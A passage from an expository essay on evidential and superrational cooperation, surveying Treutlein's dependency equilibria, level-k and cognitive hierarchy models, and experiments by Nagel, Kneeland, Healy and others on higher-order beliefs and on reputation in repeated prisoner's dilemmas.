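Here $\alpha_t$ is what players of type t do, $u_{t',t}$ is the utility that a player of type t′ produces for one of type t, and p(t′ | t) is the probability that a player of type t assigns to any other player having type t′. The first term is the utility the player produces for itself. With very many players, this term hardly matters, and the gains from cooperation depend almost entirely on the probabilities p(t′ | t).

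Treutlein also considers doubt about whether other players accept superrational reasoning or are similar enough for it to work. He argues that this doubt requires no change to the model, because one can include it in the probabilities of types. The common prior then determines all the higher-order beliefs, as it did for Alice and Bob.

In one example, each agent is one of two types, which are equally likely in the prior. All agents start with the same resources and can spend them on their own type's values or on the other's. Returns diminish, so the first resources spent on a value do the most good. The agents choose the *Nash bargaining solution*, the outcome that maximizes the product of both sides' gains relative to no agreement.

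Suppose that x units of resources produce √x units of utility, and let q be the probability that an agent gives to any other agent having the other type. If everyone spends a share y on the other type, and we ignore what an agent produces for itself, it expects to receive from each other agent

$$(1-q)\sqrt{1-y} + q\sqrt{y}.$$

This is highest when $y = q^2/\left(q^2 + (1-q)^2\right)$, which the bargaining solution selects because the two types are in symmetric positions. The gains over spending nothing on the other type are:

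| Probability of the other type, q | Share spent on the other type | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 41% |
| 0.25 | 10% | 5.4% |
| 0.1 | 1.2% | 0.6% |
| 0.05 | 0.3% | 0.14% |

When the probability q is low, halving it cuts the gain to about a quarter. Treutlein calls this a "double decrease", a term he takes from Stuart Armstrong. When agents of each type doubt that the other exists in large numbers, each devotes fewer resources to the other's values and gives less weight to what it will receive in return. If utility instead grows with the logarithm of resources, returns diminish faster, there is more to gain from trade, and the gains shrink more slowly as q falls.

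Agents here can choose how much to give, so they give less as their doubt grows, and cooperation never stops suddenly at a threshold. It does in the donation game, where Alice has to give the full amount or nothing.

The threshold returns when the agents have only two options. In another of Treutlein's examples, an agent can produce 2 units for each type, or 3 for its own type and 0 for the other. Both types are again equally likely, and agents of the same type always choose alike. With one other agent, the first option gives an agent an expected total of at most 4 units and the second at least 4.5, so no evidential agent cooperates. With ten others, if both types make the same choice, the first option gives it 22 and the second 18. The agent's own contribution to itself matters less here than the evidence its choice provides about the others.

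Treutlein proves that an outcome is a dependency equilibrium if everyone does at least as well in it as in some ordinary equilibrium without such correlations. Evidential reasoning therefore permits a wide range of compromises. But his equilibria require all players to have the same beliefs about how each type will act. He considers this assumption too restrictive unless something could align those beliefs, such as repeated interaction or mutual simulation, and uses it only as a starting point.

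## What do people believe about how others reason, and do they cooperate?

The results on common p-belief concern agents who can follow a chain of beliefs to any depth. People usually stop after a few steps. Some can't go further, while others could but doubt that the people they face reason that far. Experimenters have found ways to distinguish these explanations, and some have also measured people's doubts about what the other player wants or how they decide.

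### Models that stop after a few steps

Much of this work uses the guessing game. Everyone in a group picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average wins a prize. The average can't exceed 100, so no one has a reason to guess above 66.7. If everyone sees this, no one has a reason to guess above 44.4, and if everyone sees that too, the limit falls to 29.6. Common belief in rationality rules out every guess except 0.

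Level-k models cut this process short. A level-0 player doesn't think about the others and picks a number at random or one that stands out, so level-0 guesses average 50. A level-1 player makes the best guess against level-0 players, a level-2 player makes the best guess against level-1 players, and so on. If we ignore a player's own effect on the average, the level-k guess is 50 × (2/3)ᵏ.

It is odd to assume that everyone else is exactly one step behind. In the cognitive hierarchy model, which Colin Camerer, Teck-Hua Ho and Juin-Kuan Chong published in 2004, a player allows for all the lower levels. If f(h) is the true share of players at level h, a level-k player gives each lower level the probability

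$$g_k(h) = \frac{f(h)}{\sum_{l=0}^{k-1} f(l)}, \qquad h < k.$$

The model takes the shares from a Poisson distribution, which depends only on the average level. If that average is 1.5, for example, a level-2 player gives 0.4 to level 0 and 0.6 to level 1. She expects the others to average 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 33.3 = 40, so she guesses 26.7. Further levels follow in the same way:

| Level | Level-k guess | Cognitive hierarchy guess |
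|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 |
| 1 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| 2 | 22.2 | 26.7 |
| 3 | 14.8 | 23.9 |
| 4 | 9.9 | 22.8 |
| Limit | 0 | 22.3 |

In the cognitive hierarchy model, even unlimited thinking doesn't lead a player to guess 0, because she always allows for people who think less.

Both models end the regress by assuming that no player considers someone who thinks as deeply as she does. If Alice uses evidential decision theory and believes that Bob always stops at least one step before her, she can infer little about his choice from her own, so neither model leaves much room for superrationality.

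Nagel (1995), in *Unraveling in Guessing Games*, ran four sessions of this game with 15 to 18 people each. The average first guess was 36.7, and nobody chose 0. Almost half the guesses were close to level 1 (30 to 37) or level 2 (20 to 25), and at most a tenth were at level 3 or beyond. About 10% were above 67, which can't be right whatever the others guess. Each group played four rounds and saw the results after each one. The guesses fell over time, but not because people took more steps. The most common number was still two, counting from the previous round's average instead of 50.

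The average guess was 36.7, so the best guess was about 24.5. A game theorist who chose 0 would have lost to someone who took two steps of reasoning. Someone who guesses 33 may be unable to think further, or may have thought the game through and decided that the others would guess at random. We can't tell from the guesses alone whether players have limited competence or doubt the competence of others.

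### Ring games

Kneeland (2015), in *Identifying Higher-Order Rationality*, designed games that reveal more about each person. Four players form a ring, and each player's earnings depend on their own act and the next player's, with player 4's depending on player 1's. Player 4 has a dominant act, so he can choose it without any belief about the others. Player 3 can work out what to do if he believes that player 4 is rational. Player 2 needs one more order of belief than player 3, and player 1 needs one more than player 2.

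Each subject played all four positions in two such rings, with three acts to choose from each time. The rings differed only in player 4's payoffs, which made a different act dominant for him. A subject who is rational but has no belief in other people's rationality should respond to this change only when playing position 4. With each further order of belief, the response should reach one more position. Kneeland's data cover 116 people:

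| Order of rationality | Positions in which the choice responds | Subjects |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | no such pattern | 7 |
| 1 | 4 | 27 |
| 2 | 4 and 3 | 31 |
| 3 | 4, 3 and 2 | 25 |
| 4 or more | all four | 26 |

So about 71% were rational and believed that others were, 44% also held the second-order belief, and 22% held the third-order one. The choices of 79 subjects fitted a pattern exactly, and Kneeland classified the rest by allowing for errors. Cerigioni, Germano and colleagues (2021) warn that the choice of game can also affect the order that an experimenter assigns to a person, and they propose a modified ring game to deal with this.

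Kneeland's classification does not show why a subject stopped at a particular order. Someone at order 2 may be unable to follow the chain further, or may doubt that others can. She may also suspect that others care about something besides their own earnings or use a different decision rule.

### Doubt about the other player's method

Friedenberg and Kneeland (2023), in *Is Bounded Reasoning about Rationality Driven by Limited Ability?*, separate limited ability from some of these doubts. They call a player *strategic* if she has some method for choosing, whether or not it maximizes expected utility. Their simplest example has two players, here Ida and Joe, who play two games. Ida has a dominant act in both, but the order of her acts differs, so it is a in the first game and d in the second. Joe's payoffs are the same in both:

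| | Ida: a | Ida: b | Ida: c | Ida: d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Joe: a** | 8 | 14 | 4 | 18 |
| **Joe: b** | 16 | 4 | 2 | 10 |
| **Joe: c** | 15 | 17 | 4 | 4 |
| **Joe: d** | 14 | 6 | 20 | 10 |

If Joe is sure that Ida is rational, he chooses b in the first game and a in the second. If he thinks she has no method, he expects her to behave the same way in both games and chooses the same act in both.

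But suppose he gives probability 0.8 to her being rational and 0.2 to her picking the act that might pay her lucky number, 6. That act is c in the first game and a in the second. In the first game he now expects 15.2 from d and 13.2 from b, so he chooses d. In the second he still chooses a. His choices show that he thought about Ida's reasoning but did not fully trust her to maximize expected utility.

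In the experiment, people played all four positions in a pair of ring games built on this idea. At least 60% reasoned about other people's methods to a higher order than they reasoned about other people's rationality, so limited ability can't explain where their reasoning about rationality stopped. On average they also earned more than the others, so their doubts about other people's rationality may have been sensible.

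Mistakes do not explain the result either. Friedenberg and Kneeland gave a second group the same games with only Ida's payoffs changed. The change makes no difference to someone who is certain that Ida is rational. Careless subjects would have made the same mistakes in both versions, but the two groups chose differently.

Most subjects seemed to think that others might follow a simple rule of thumb. The choices of 88% fitted a model in which the other player is either rational or tends towards acts with a higher maximum, minimum or total payoff. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to Alice and Bob's doubt, but it doesn't show which rule people had in mind, because all three rules rank the acts in these games in the same order, with the dominant act first. It therefore measures doubt about whether others can be relied on to choose dominant acts at all. The design also can't distinguish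 an odd decision rule from an odd preference, since Ida might simply *like* being paid 6.

### Asking people what they want and believe

Healy (2024), in *Epistemic Experiments*, measured preferences and beliefs directly. In one of his experiments, 150 people played five two-player games and answered questions about each, and their pay depended partly on their answers. To measure how much a subject valued an outcome, he asked what chance of $20 for both players she would find equally good. She also said how likely the other player was to choose each act and gave her best guess at the other's preferences and beliefs. After a short lesson on expected utility, she estimated the probability that the other's choice was "consistent", meaning that it maximized expected utility according to the other's own answers.

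In the prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators got $10 each and two defectors got $5 each. A defector paired with a cooperator got $15, and the cooperator got $1. About 30% of the subjects cooperated. Their stated preferences were varied:

- 68% preferred to defect whatever the other did;
- about 20% preferred to cooperate with a cooperator and defect against a defector;
- 9.5% preferred to cooperate whatever the other did;
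- about 3% preferred to do the opposite of the other player.

For 24 of the 45 cooperators whose answers Healy could use, cooperating was the best choice given their own preferences and beliefs. It was not for the other 21, 18 of whom had said they preferred the outcome of defecting whatever the other player did. Healy thinks they valued the act of cooperating for its own sake, which his questions about outcomes could not measure.

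Another possible explanation is that some cooperators are evidential reasoners. Suppose one cares only about her own money and thinks the other player will cooperate with probability 0.7 if she does and 0.2 if she doesn't. She expects $7.30 from cooperating and $7 from defecting, so she cooperates. Having decided, she tells Healy that the other player will cooperate with probability 0.7. He applies that number to both of her options, calculates that she should expect $12 from defecting, and counts her as irrational. His data can't distinguish her from someone who cooperates on principle.

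In another experiment with 32 pairs, the second player saw the first player's choice before deciding. Nobody who saw a defection cooperated, while 8 of the 12 who saw cooperation did. An evidential reasoner who knows the other player's choice would normally defect in both cases, and someone who values cooperating regardless of what the other does would cooperate in both. The pattern looks more like reciprocity, though the numbers are small and people may behave differently when they don't know the other player's choice.

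Another game in the first experiment tests decision rules more directly. One player had a dominant act, and all 75 people in that role chose it. The other player could choose a safe act, which paid $5 or $10, or a risky one, which paid $15 if the first player chose the dominant act and $1 otherwise. All 67 second players with selfish preferences thought the dominant act likely enough that the risky act had the higher expected utility, but 14 chose the safe one. Those 14 apparently did not maximize expected utility, so anyone who predicted their choices by assuming they did would have been wrong. But only 2 of 30 people chose the safe act when Healy left out the questions, so the questions may have encouraged caution.

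Healy found that people who departed from expected utility in one game were no more likely to do so in another. This is the study's most awkward result for the theory of types, because Alice's table of types treats Bob's decision theory as a lasting fact about him. If people use different rules in different games, watching Bob in one game may reveal little about his rule in the next.

Healy can identify doubt about payoffs because he asks subjects to guess each other's preferences. He can't separate doubt about competence from doubt about the decision rule, because an opponent who isn't "consistent" may have made a mistake or may be deliberately following another rule.

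### Beliefs about what others believe

A person can be right about other people but wrong about what they think of each other. Calford and Chakraborty's *Higher-order beliefs in a Sequential Social Dilemma* (2025) studied this with a four-player game in which people move one after another and their moves reveal several orders of belief. Subjects reached the predicted equilibrium less than 5% of the time, even though in separate tests most were self-interested, expected others to be rational and had accurate first-order beliefs.

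According to Healy's summary, the problem was often that a player believed one thing about an opponent but thought other people believed something else. Alice might correctly think that Carol is selfish but expect Bob to think that Carol is generous. Calford and Chakraborty estimate that fewer than 10% of their subjects had consistent first- and higher-order beliefs. Consistency in this sense is stricter than the coherence condition in a belief hierarchy, because coherence allows Alice to think that Bob is mistaken.

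The beliefs in this study are about other people's preferences, and separate tests check whether ordinary selfishness or limited rationality could explain the results. The study doesn't examine doubt about decision rules. But if people form beliefs about decision theories in the same way, Alice can't assume that Bob's opinion of her is accurate just because most people's first-order opinions are.

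### How doubt can sustain cooperation

So far, doubt has mostly made cooperation harder. In 1982, David Kreps, Paul Milgrom, John Roberts and Robert Wilson showed that it can make cooperation easier when two people play a prisoner's dilemma many times.

Suppose Alice and Bob repeat the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1 for a fixed number of rounds. Both care only about their own total payoff and treat their choices as independent, as causal reasoners would. If all this is common knowledge, they defect in the last round. Nothing they do in the round before can change that, so they defect there too, and the same argument applies to every earlier round.

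Now suppose Bob gives a small probability δ to Alice playing tit for tat. Cooperation can then survive for the following reasons:

1. If a selfish Alice defects first, Bob learns that she isn't playing tit for tat, and both defect from then on. She gets 3 for that round and nothing afterwards.
2. If Bob will cooperate for at least one more round, she does better to imitate tit for tat now and defect later. Waiting one round gives her 2 + 3 = 5.
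3. With m rounds left, Bob can defect throughout or cooperate until Alice defects. Against tit for tat, he gets 3 from the first plan and 2m from the second. Against a selfish Alice who defects for good after the first defection, the second plan costs him at most 2 more than the first. It is therefore better if δ(2m − 3) > 2(1 − δ), or

$$m > \frac{1}{\delta} + \frac{1}{2}.$$

4. Near the end, the incentive to imitate disappears. Bob will defect in the last round whatever happens, so a selfish Alice gains nothing by cooperating in the round before it. Bob cooperates in that round only if he now gives tit for tat a probability of more than 1/3, because he pays 1 for a chance of getting 3 in the last round.

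If δ is 0.01, the comparison in step 3 favours cooperating whenever more than 100 rounds are left. That step compares only two simple plans, but Kreps and his co-authors proved that, in general, the number of rounds in which anyone defects has an upper limit that depends on δ and the payoffs but not on the length of the game. In a long enough game, the players therefore cooperate most of the time.

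The doubt can also be about what the other player believes. Suppose Bob knows that Alice is selfish, but she thinks he may still believe that she plays tit for tat. She then has a reason to keep cooperating as if she did, and he has a reason to cooperate until shortly before the end. The same kind of reasoning prevented cooperation in the electronic mail game because the chain of doubts ended in someone who was sure to choose the uncooperative act, but here it supports cooperation because the chain ends in someone who rewards it. This requires later rounds, so it does not help if Alice and Bob meet only once.

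### Do people cooperate for this reason?

Experiments give this theory mixed support. James Andreoni and John Miller reported in 1993 that people who played ten rounds with the same partner cooperated more than people who changed partners every round. They cooperated even more when they had a good chance of facing a computer that played tit for tat. Caleb Cox and colleagues found in 2015 that showing people their partners' past behaviour increased cooperation, although this information should have left less room for building a false reputation. Healy, one of Cox's co-authors, regards that experiment and a 2016 study by John Kagel and Peter McGee as refutations of the 1982 theory.

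He proposes a simpler explanation, in which selfish players cooperate early because they expect to meet people who really are generous. His evidence comes from Centipede games with six moves, in which two players take turns to end the game ("take") or let it continue ("pass"). He varied how much a player risked by passing:

| | Low risk | High risk |
|---|---|---|
| Number of players | 54 | 62 |
| Loss if the other takes next | $1 | $14 or more |
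| Gain if the other passes and one then takes | $5 | $4 |
| Cases in which a player preferred to pass whatever the other did | 44% | 9% |
| Games that ended at the first move | none | 68% |

When passing cost little, many people were willing to give up a dollar to give the other player several more. A selfish player could then pass in the hope that the other player was generous, without pretending to be generous themselves. When generosity cost more, both it and early passing nearly disappeared.

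This fits Healy's explanation, but his evidence about what the selfish players believed is weaker. Selfish players usually guessed that the other player was selfish too. He found only a weak link between expecting the other player to pass and thinking that player rational, and it could be due to chance. Generous players usually guessed that others were generous. People therefore seem to use their own preferences as evidence about other people's, much as an evidential Alice uses her choice. But a guess about someone's preferences is not a prediction that both players will act alike.

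Benndorf, Kübler and Normann (2025), in *Information Unraveling and Limited Depth of Reasoning*, test whether people keep information private that theory predicts they will reveal because they think only a limited number of steps ahead about each other. Gill and Rosokha (2026), in *Identifying level-k reasoning in repeated games*, apply level-k models to the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Their players choose whole strategies and have beliefs about others' strategies, which is closer to the 1982 theory than guessing another player's single move.

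These experiments do not measure whether people expect others to reason causally or evidentially. A first step would be to ask each subject how likely the other player is to cooperate if the subject cooperates, and how likely if the subject defects. But Healy points out that an experimenter can't reward subjects for accurate beliefs about what would have happened if they had chosen differently. Forcing a subject to take the other act wouldn't help, because an act chosen for her is no evidence about how people like her decide.
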